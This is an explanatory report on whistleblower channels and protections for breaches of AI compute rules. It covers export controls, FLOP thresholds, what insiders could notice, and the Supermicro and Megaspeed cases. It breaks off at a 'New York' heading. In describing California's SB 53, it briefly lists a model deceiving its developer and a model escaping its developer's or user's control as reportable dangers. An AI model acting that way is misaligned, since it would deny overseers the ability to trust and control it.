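# Whistleblower channels for breaches of AI compute rules by cloud providers and developers

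## What are compute rules, and what is a whistleblower channel?

A compute rule is a legal duty or limit tied to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, or to the use of those chips. Compute is processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Some compute rules restrict who may buy the chips. Others restrict who may use them through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power from its data centres. Others require a developer, a company that trains AI models, to tell a government when a model's training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

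A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. A whistleblower channel is the route the report takes, with rules on who may use it, who receives the report and what happens next. Channels matter for compute rules because much of the evidence of a breach is in billing records, customer files and engineers' logs that outsiders rarely see.

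### Why governments regulate compute

Officials can count leading AI chips and follow them from factory to buyer. Each chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a company needs thousands of them to train a large model, along with a building, a power supply and a cooling system. Software and data are harder to track because anyone can copy them in seconds and leave little trace.

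Training has also become more concentrated because of its scale. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) puts the growth in training compute since 2010 at a factor of 55 million. It argues that most developers could not afford their own data centres at that scale, so they rented from cloud providers, most of them in the United States. These providers already keep the figures a regulator would want, because they bill customers by the chip-hour, and anyone who knows the type of chip can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations.

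The usual unit for that total is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A chip such as Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at most, and a training run typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand such chips therefore perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, they pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and the California and New York threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a little under ten months.

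A compute threshold is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so Egan and Heim wanted the government to reassess any threshold periodically. They also distinguished selling chips from renting them out. A government cannot recall a chip once it has left the country, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment and can see how much computation that customer uses. Rental is therefore easier to control in principle, provided that somebody checks who the customer is.

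### US export controls on AI chips

The oldest of the rules are the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 to slow China's development of advanced AI. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, decides who may send advanced chips, and the servers that contain them, and to whom. The controls bind whoever exports the goods, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. That person breaches the controls by moving the goods without a required licence or by ignoring a licence's conditions.

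Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains, a seller has needed one for any buyer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company's headquarters, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needs a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, companies asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it did.

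In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider applications to sell chips of the H200's class to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions include independent testing of the chips in the United States, proof of adequate security at the recipient, and checks to keep unauthorised customers from using the chips remotely. A seller with a valid licence can now break the rules if the chips are secured or used differently from what the applicant promised.

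### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For most of this period, companies legally barred from buying advanced chips could still rent them. BIS had said in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies built businesses on that view. One was Megaspeed International, which filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

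The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. It requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. This applies wherever the data centre is. The rental itself still does not count as an export. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier who avoids finding out has no defence. The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

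Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. BIS places the H200 in a class below 21,000 TPP, so reaching the limit takes more than 570 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, and with 16-bit numbers, a data centre exactly at the limit would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore covers rentals much smaller than those leading developers use to train their models. BIS adds together sites that share work and data as a single system ("linked data centers"), so operators cannot escape the rule by spreading a customer across them.

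The duty to obtain a licence can also arise long after the chips are sold. For example, an operator in Europe might buy chips lawfully in 2025 to serve European customers, then in 2027 begin renting capacity above the limit to a Chinese-owned company. The change of use itself requires a licence, which the operator must obtain even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media use to choose what to display.

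Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. They are exempt if the chips are going to a company with a US headquarters or parent and they file the required reports.

Parts of the rule may still change, because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" some of BIS's claims about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule. Someone who saw such a rental in 2025 cannot be sure that it was a breach, but could be much more confident if it continued without a licence in March 2027.

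### Thresholds for training runs

European and state laws attach duties to the amount of computation that goes into a model, regardless of who owns the chips. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. That period starts when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met", as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, so the duty can arise during training. Missing the deadline is a breach. The Act has applied to such models since August 2025, but only to those on the EU market. Models in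 research or prototyping before release are exempt, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, so a developer that trains a very large model without releasing it may not have to notify the Commission.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define which companies are "frontier developers" and so have certain duties, though declaring the training run is not one of them. In the text of the law archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, and a company qualifies once it has started training with the intention of passing the threshold. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model, and must inform the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering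 it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Any frontier developer that makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk breaches the law, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies the threshold, the revenue cutoff and the ban on misleading statements. The amended text shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and assigns the work to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

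Under both state laws, a company that wrongly claims to have stayed below 10^26 FLOP escapes every duty that depends on the threshold. California's legislators recognized this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether people outside a company could verify which companies meet them.

### Proposals that never became rules

US federal law lacks the two duties that would bear most directly on cloud providers and developers. One is a general know-your-customer check, which would require providers to establish who a customer is and what the customer will do with the service. Banks have long had to carry out such checks, and Egan and Heim proposed extending them to compute. Their scheme would have applied only above a set number of operations, and would have required providers to verify customers, look for fraud, keep records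 and report to the government any customer that matched an official high-risk profile. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version for foreign customers of US cloud providers, but it never made the proposal final.

Federal law also does not require companies to report large training runs. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or that had very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and BIS did not adopt the proposal. An engineer in Texas who discovers that their employer has trained an enormous model without disclosing it therefore has no federal breach to report on the basis of that fact alone.

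BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Before BIS regulated remote access, the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would have covered it by statute, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The duty to investigate customers in the November rule now partly serves as a know-your-customer scheme, but it is meant only to find Chinese and other embargoed ownership. It would not reveal a dangerous project run by an American or a Norwegian customer.

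### Four types of breach

The rules overlap and use different vocabularies, but the ways of breaking them fall into four types.

| Type of breach | Example | Rules concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | A Malaysian buyer obtains servers under a licence and resells them to a company in China | US export controls |
| Forbidden or unchecked customers | A cloud provider rents capacity above 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese-owned company without a licence, or never investigates who owns its customer | The November 2026 remote-access rule |
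| Undeclared training runs or data centres | A developer sells a model in the EU and does not tell the Commission that training passed 10^25 FLOP; an exporter sends chips to a US company's data centre in Thailand and files no report | The EU AI Act; the November 2026 rule |
| False declarations | A buyer invents an end user for a licence application; a developer misstates how it follows its own safety framework | US export controls; SB 53; the RAISE Act from 2027 |

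One scheme often involves several types of breach. Smugglers who divert chips usually need false papers, and a provider that wants to keep a forbidden customer may record a shell company as the customer instead. It still helps to separate the types, because different employees see them and different authorities can punish them. For example, BIS can't punish a developer for failing to notify the Commission, and the Commission can't punish someone for smuggling Nvidia servers. The legal basis for treating undeclared training runs as breaches is the weakest, because only the EU's rule makes failing to report a run a breach in itself.

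### The five choices behind a channel

Whoever sets up a channel has to decide who may report, to whom, about what, with what protection and for what reward. SB 53 contains a simple example. Besides requiring developers to report their own incidents, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to create a mechanism for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident.

That allows anyone to report. Other channels accept reports only from employees, which excludes contractors, former staff and people at suppliers or customers. A narrow rule reduces the number of poor reports, but it can exclude people such as the technician from an outside firm who installed the servers.

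The Californian mechanism accepts only reports of critical safety incidents, which fall into four categories: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control over a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Someone who knows only about diverted chips or a hidden training run could not report it there.

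What happens to a report depends partly on who receives it. An authority needs the legal power to act, the expertise to understand the report and enough staff for triage, which means sorting out the reports worth investigating. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review reports from the public. The authority must also be willing to act. BIS is the obvious place to send a report about chips, yet its press release credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. TechSpot reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had obstructed action on Megaspeed. An insider who followed that dispute might reasonably have been unsure where to send a report about the company.

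Whistleblower protection covers both the reporter's name and the reporter's job. A report is anonymous if the recipient cannot identify the reporter. With a confidential report, the recipient knows the name and must keep it secret. This makes follow-up questions easier, but the reporter has to rely on the recipient to do so. Neither arrangement helps once an employer has guessed who made the report, so many laws also forbid employers from retaliating through dismissal, demotion, harassment or a lawsuit. SB 53 and EU law both have such provisions for employees.

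The last choice is whether to pay whistleblowers an award, usually a share of the fine that their report led to. Awards are generally given only for original information, meaning information the authority did not already have. The Californian mechanism offers no awards. A US bill would introduce them for reports of export-control violations.

Reporting can also be internal, to a regulator, or public. Internal reports go to a manager, a compliance department, a company hotline or the board. This can be the quickest remedy, since a compliance officer can stop a shipment the same day, and a company that discloses its own violation to BIS can expect a lighter penalty. It works badly when the people who receive the report approved the sale, and it may give them time to alter the records. Reporting to a regulator avoids that risk and reaches someone who can compel documents and impose fines, though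 often slowly. Public reporting, through a journalist, a campaign group or direct publication, is the only kind that still works when both the company and the regulator would rather ignore the breach. It also exposes the reporter most, because legal protection tends to be weakest there and the evidence may contain trade secrets or security details. An engineer might use all three in turn, first warning the compliance department, then writing to BIS, and months later calling a newspaper, and their legal position would be different each time.

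## Who would know that a compute rule had been broken, and how have breaches come to light?

Large AI projects employ hundreds of people, and a company that breaks a compute rule can rarely keep all of them from noticing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which examines how states could check one another's compliance with a future AI treaty, lists the employees who would have information about each kind of violation.

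In one list of likely witnesses to treaty violations, the fewest people would know about a false statement concerning a declared project, such as a faked safety test. They would be the researchers and engineers who worked on the project and the executives who ordered or discussed the deception. If a developer secretly used a known data centre for an undeclared project, the staff who manage the computing cluster would also know. A hidden data centre would involve far more people: construction workers, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and employees in finance, procurement and legal departments. This suggests that a company could hide how it uses its chips more easily than it could hide the chips themselves. However, the list is based on reasoning about which jobs each deception requires, because there are no past treaty violations to test it against.

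### What different staff would see

Baker and colleagues had treaties in mind, so their list leaves out some people who matter under today's rules, such as the staff who check a cloud provider's customers. The table below adds them and sorts everyone by the four types of breach.

| Type of breach | Staff who might notice | What they might see |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | Sales staff at server makers and resellers; freight and warehouse workers; data-centre technicians | Orders too large for the buyer's premises; a delivery address that differs from the declared one; servers that nobody ever unpacks |
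| Forbidden or unchecked customers | Sales and customer-check staff; finance staff; support engineers | A parent company in China; payments from a firm that is not on the contract; a customer file with no record of ownership |
| Undeclared training runs or data centres | Training engineers; staff who schedule jobs on the cluster; technicians; procurement staff | One job that occupies thousands of chips for months; large purchases of chips or power for a site that the company never mentions |
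| False declarations | Compliance and legal staff; researchers who ran the tests | A filed or published document that contradicts their own records or results |

Diverted chips leave the longest paper trail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips reach their users. Some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo, and others from small resellers around the world, which get their stock from a few large distributors. A different company holds records at each step. The seller has the purchase order and a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. The freight company has tracking data and a bill of lading or air waybill, which lists the contents of the shipment and the parties to it. The warehouse has a report of what arrived.

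If the chips went to the wrong place, some of these documents should conflict, but a clerk normally sees only one or two of them. Smugglers can also forge documents, which is why Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as a weak safeguard on their own. A worker who handled the goods can contradict a forged document. US record-keeping rules do not require most buyers to keep a log of the chips on site, so technicians who see the racks every day may know things that appear in no official record, and may have a better count of the chips than BIS does.

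What employees know can also affect whether the company has broken the law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had "knowledge" that it intended to divert them. Warning signs create a duty to ask questions, so a salesperson's email about a suspicious buyer may remove the company's best defence. Managers therefore have good reason to act on such an email or, if they are dishonest, to tell staff not to put suspicions in writing.

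False declarations are hard to spot because a witness must know both what happened and what the company told the authorities. A sales manager may know who the real buyer is without seeing the licence application, and the compliance officer who files the application may believe it is accurate. Departures from a safety framework are easier to spot. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so a researcher can compare the published text with what the company does.

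### What a technician can work out about a training run

Suppose that a developer trains a model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second, and this run achieves 40 per cent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations is five times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and half of California's threshold of 10^26. Different people would know different parts of the calculation behind that total.

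| Quantity | Value in the example | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | 16,000 H100s | Technicians, procurement and finance staff |
| Maximum speed of each chip | About 10^15 FLOP per second | Anyone, because Nvidia publishes it |
| Time the chips were running | 90 days | Technicians, schedulers, billing staff |
| Share of the maximum speed achieved | 40 per cent | The training team |
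| Share of the chips working on this one model | All of them | The training team and schedulers |

A technician who multiplies the first three numbers gets about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the most computation the chips could have done. A finance clerk could reach the same figure from a cloud provider's invoice, which would show about 35 million chip-hours.

The share of maximum speed is much harder for anyone outside the training team to find out. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware, and that there is no simple way to deduce it, even from measurements of a chip's power use. However, the technician may not need an exact figure. The run passes the EU's threshold if the chips achieve 8 per cent of their maximum speed, and California's if they achieve 80 per cent. Since Baker and colleagues say that training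 runs commonly reach about 50 per cent, the technician could be fairly confident that a single training run had passed the EU's threshold but not California's.

That confidence about California depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here, and at 40 per cent of the higher speed the total would be almost exactly 10^26 operations. Only the training team would normally know which format the run used. They could also calculate the total without counting chips. The usual approximation is six operations multiplied by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens would need about 5 × 10^25 operations.

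The technician is least able to know what is in the last row of the table. If the chips spent the 90 days training 20 separate models of equal size, each would have used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. A technician on the data centre floor might see little difference between this and a single large training run, but the staff who schedule jobs could tell them apart at once.

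Even a complete calculation would not prove a breach of the EU rule, because a breach also depends on whether the developer notified the Commission, which mainly legal and compliance staff would know. Baker and colleagues point out that employees who are unaware of any violation may still know something inconsistent with their company's declarations. They suggest asking such employees to check the declarations that concern their own work, under a protocol that makes contact safe. A channel that accepts reports only from people who can name the offence would miss most of this information.

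The November 2026 rule on remote access is simpler for a technician to apply, because its limit depends on the chips' capacity and not on how heavily they are used. At 16-bit precision, each H100 counts for about 16,000 units of total processing performance, so the 16,000 chips in the example come to about 256 million units, more than 20 times the limit of 12 million. A cloud provider's technician who knows that all these chips serve one customer can tell that the customer is over the limit. To identify a breach, the technician would also need to know who ultimately owns the customer, which the sales and customer-check staff should have on file.

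### The Singapore tip and the Huawei teardown

In all the best-known breaches so far, hardware reached a forbidden buyer, usually with the help of false declarations. These cases are probably a small part of the total. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that smugglers probably took hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips into China in about two years, and describes BIS and the industry as "largely in the dark" about where and how the smuggling happens. The brief argues for a US bill to reward informants, so IAPS has an interest in stressing how little the government finds out by itself.

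In March 2025 the authorities in Singapore arrested three people for smuggling AI servers worth $390 million, acting on an anonymous tip. IAPS cites the case as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. That may be right, but the sender could equally have been a competitor or a business partner with a grievance. Staff at the companies that sold, financed and shipped the servers would have been in a position to know earlier. The case shows that an authority can act on an anonymous report, at least when it contains enough for investigators to check, and that a reporting channel in the country where the goods are can work even though the rule is American.

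The breach involving Huawei, the Chinese technology company, was much larger. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, produced more than 2.9 million AI chip dies that ended up with Huawei. A die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's work. Huawei was under US sanctions and obtained the dies through front companies. According to IAPS, they were enough for more than a million of its Ascend 910C processors, far more than Chinese factories could have supplied at the time. An independent firm, rather than a report, brought the breach to light when it took apart a Huawei chip and recognised the die inside as TSMC's. At the time of the IAPS brief, TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion.

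A teardown can only happen once somebody has the finished product, and by then most of the damage may be done. People at the front companies must have known much earlier who the real customer was. Some of TSMC's staff knew what the design looked like and how many dies the customer wanted, though that doesn't mean any of them suspected Huawei. An employee who did suspect could have told a manager, which meant questioning a large order, or written to BIS, which meant reporting an employer to a foreign government with no prospect of a reward from BIS.

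### The Supermicro prosecution

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men over sales by Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of the servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Servers worth at least $510 million went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

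Two of the men worked for Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice president and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office. The third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was an outside broker. Supermicro itself is not a defendant, as the company stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

The company's compliance staff had concerns well before the arrests. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that the staff put holds on shipments and began audits as the buyer's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Prosecutors say that auditors who visited in August 2025 saw non-working replicas in place of servers that were already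 in China.

On this account, staff used the internal channel and it failed because people senior to them were part of the scheme. The compliance team could have gone to BIS instead. BIS would want to know when an executive lifts a hold without a convincing explanation, and reporting that requires no technical knowledge. The Justice Department alleges that a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they left for China. Its workers would have had even better evidence because they handled the goods, but many of them may not have known that the shipments needed a licence.

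It is unclear whether anyone reported the scheme to the government. In its announcement, the Justice Department credits the FBI, BIS and its own lawyers with the investigation but does not explain what prompted it. Prosecutors have good reasons to keep an informant's role secret, so the public record probably understates how often insiders help.

Employees at smaller companies have fewer people to report to. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An employee who suspected him would have needed an outside channel from the start.

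### Megaspeed and the Nvidia hearings

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors extended the Supermicro case to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive. Shao is accused of conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers.

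The new indictment describes unusually early doubts about a buyer. Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in or around late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a news summary written with AI tools. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's checks, and Liaw allegedly arranged for more than 1,000 servers to go through another buyer. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to break export-control law. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

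Government investigators and Nvidia had concerns soon afterwards. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia says it blocked further sales the following month. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees that the block came later, in October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), which relies on CNBC's reporting. Whichever date is right, staff at two major suppliers had stopped trusting Megaspeed about a year or more before the affair became a political scandal.

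The public learned about Megaspeed mostly from outsiders. The New York Times published an investigation in October 2025. In May 2026, Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), reported that Megaspeed had closer ties to China than Nvidia had admitted. According to *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026), an opinion piece highly critical of the company, Bloomberg used customs records to estimate that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had received at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including about 136,000 chips.

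Customs records can show that chips arrived in Malaysia, but someone has to inspect the data centre to find out whether they stayed there. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims*, reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation after inspectors found Nvidia equipment still sealed at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre, which suggested that the company meant to send it elsewhere. If this is accurate, any technician at the site could also have seen the sealed equipment. Chips that were unpacked and running for a Chinese customer would have been weaker evidence of a breach, since renting them out was generally lawful until November 2026.

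The allegations remain unproven. Megaspeed says the reports are "not supported by verifiable evidence" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025 and Opens Internal Probe* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China. In a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, he accepted that some had been diverted, according to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who took part. Huang also told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

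The committee's Republican majority said that Huang could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to the company. Nvidia's sales and compliance staff ought to be able to answer both questions. They may have had an internal channel, because the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, says its members let employees report illegal chip diversion anonymously, though IAPS notes that the association has not specified which companies do so.

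An internal report about Megaspeed would also have faced a conflict of interest at the top of Nvidia. CEO Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive to whom he is not related, and senators questioned him about it on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The attorney general has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

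The problem may have extended to the sales department. Nvidia is investigating its former sales chief over a relationship with a Supermicro executive, and has delayed its quarterly accounts because of weaknesses in its internal controls, according to Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia is probing its ex-sales chief*. An employee could not have known about all these connections, so could not have judged how safe it was to report a suspicion internally.

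Whistleblowers have several outside channels. The prosecutors' office that brought the Supermicro case runs a whistleblower programme, and the House committee on China, which welcomed the new charges in *Moolenaar* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), invites whistleblowers to email it. The Commerce Department was the obvious place to send a tip, but it already had some of the evidence. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the department halted its investigation of Megaspeed after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter, the formal notice BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has asked Commerce for every such letter since January 2025. If officials had strong suspicions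 in 2025 and did not act on them, another tip to the same department might have changed little unless it contained proof the department could not ignore.

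## What protects a person who reports a breach today?

If a member of Supermicro's compliance staff in California had written to BIS in 2025 about the shipment holds that two colleagues were allegedly trying to remove, California's general employment law would largely have determined whether the company could lawfully fire that person for it. The newer laws written for AI mainly protect safety staff at the largest developers, and mainly cover catastrophic risks and the developers' own published documents. Anyone who knows about a breach of a compute rule has to work out which law, if any, covers their job, the rule that was broken and the office they want to write to.

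### California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code applies to employees in every industry. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, it forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who tells a government agency, or a manager with authority over them, about conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. The protection holds even if the employee turns out to be wrong. Smuggling servers to China breaks federal law and BIS is a government agency, so the compliance worker's letter would fit section 1102.5 well. A contractor who wrote the same letter would generally have no claim, because the section covers only employees. It also doesn't protect an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law.

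SB 53 added protection for some warnings about dangers that break no law. Under the new section 1107.1 (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, 2025), a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths seems to fall short of the threshold, and that the toll of a new kind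 of accident is extremely hard to estimate.

The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a "federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. According to LawAI, "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, which would exclude the House committee on China that invites tips by email. It is also unclear what the Attorney General could do with a warning about a danger that breaks no law, because the office has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases.

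Protection depends largely on who counts as a covered employee, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The tracked changes in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that earlier versions of the bill protected any employee. The bill's sponsor later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

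The word "illusion" fits warnings about dangers better than reports of illegal conduct. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves other employees' rights under section 1102.5, so an engineer or accountant outside the safety team can still report that the company has broken SB 53. For instance, the company may have misstated how it follows its safety framework, or ignored the law's duties after its training passed the threshold.

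Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken, which implies some kind of two-way mailbox, since it may not know who the reporter is. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report. That exception would matter in a case like Supermicro's, where one of the accused sat on the board.

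The law leaves most of the channel's design to the company. LawAI notes that a developer could put its own lawyers in charge, although their duty is to the company, and that nothing explicitly stops it from trying to identify who sent a report. This may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. An employee also needs only "good faith" to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports a hunch and is then identified could therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company retaliates.

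These duties apply to few companies. In January 2026, LawAI could identify from public information only one large frontier developer, OpenAI, and one smaller one, xAI. The number has probably risen since, as developers have trained larger models. A cloud provider that only rents out chips is not a frontier developer, whatever the size of its data centres, so SB 53 does not require it to have a channel.

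An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the developer's decision. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons. Without this rule, an employee would find it very hard to win a dispute about motive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

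A California court can also grant temporary relief before the trial, and an appeal does not suspend it. When deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. These remedies probably deter developers more than the state's fine for retaliation does. LawAI puts that fine at up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53.

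Little public evidence exists so far of how the system works in practice. California exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and the Attorney General has until January 2027 to begin publishing annual summaries of them, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

### New York

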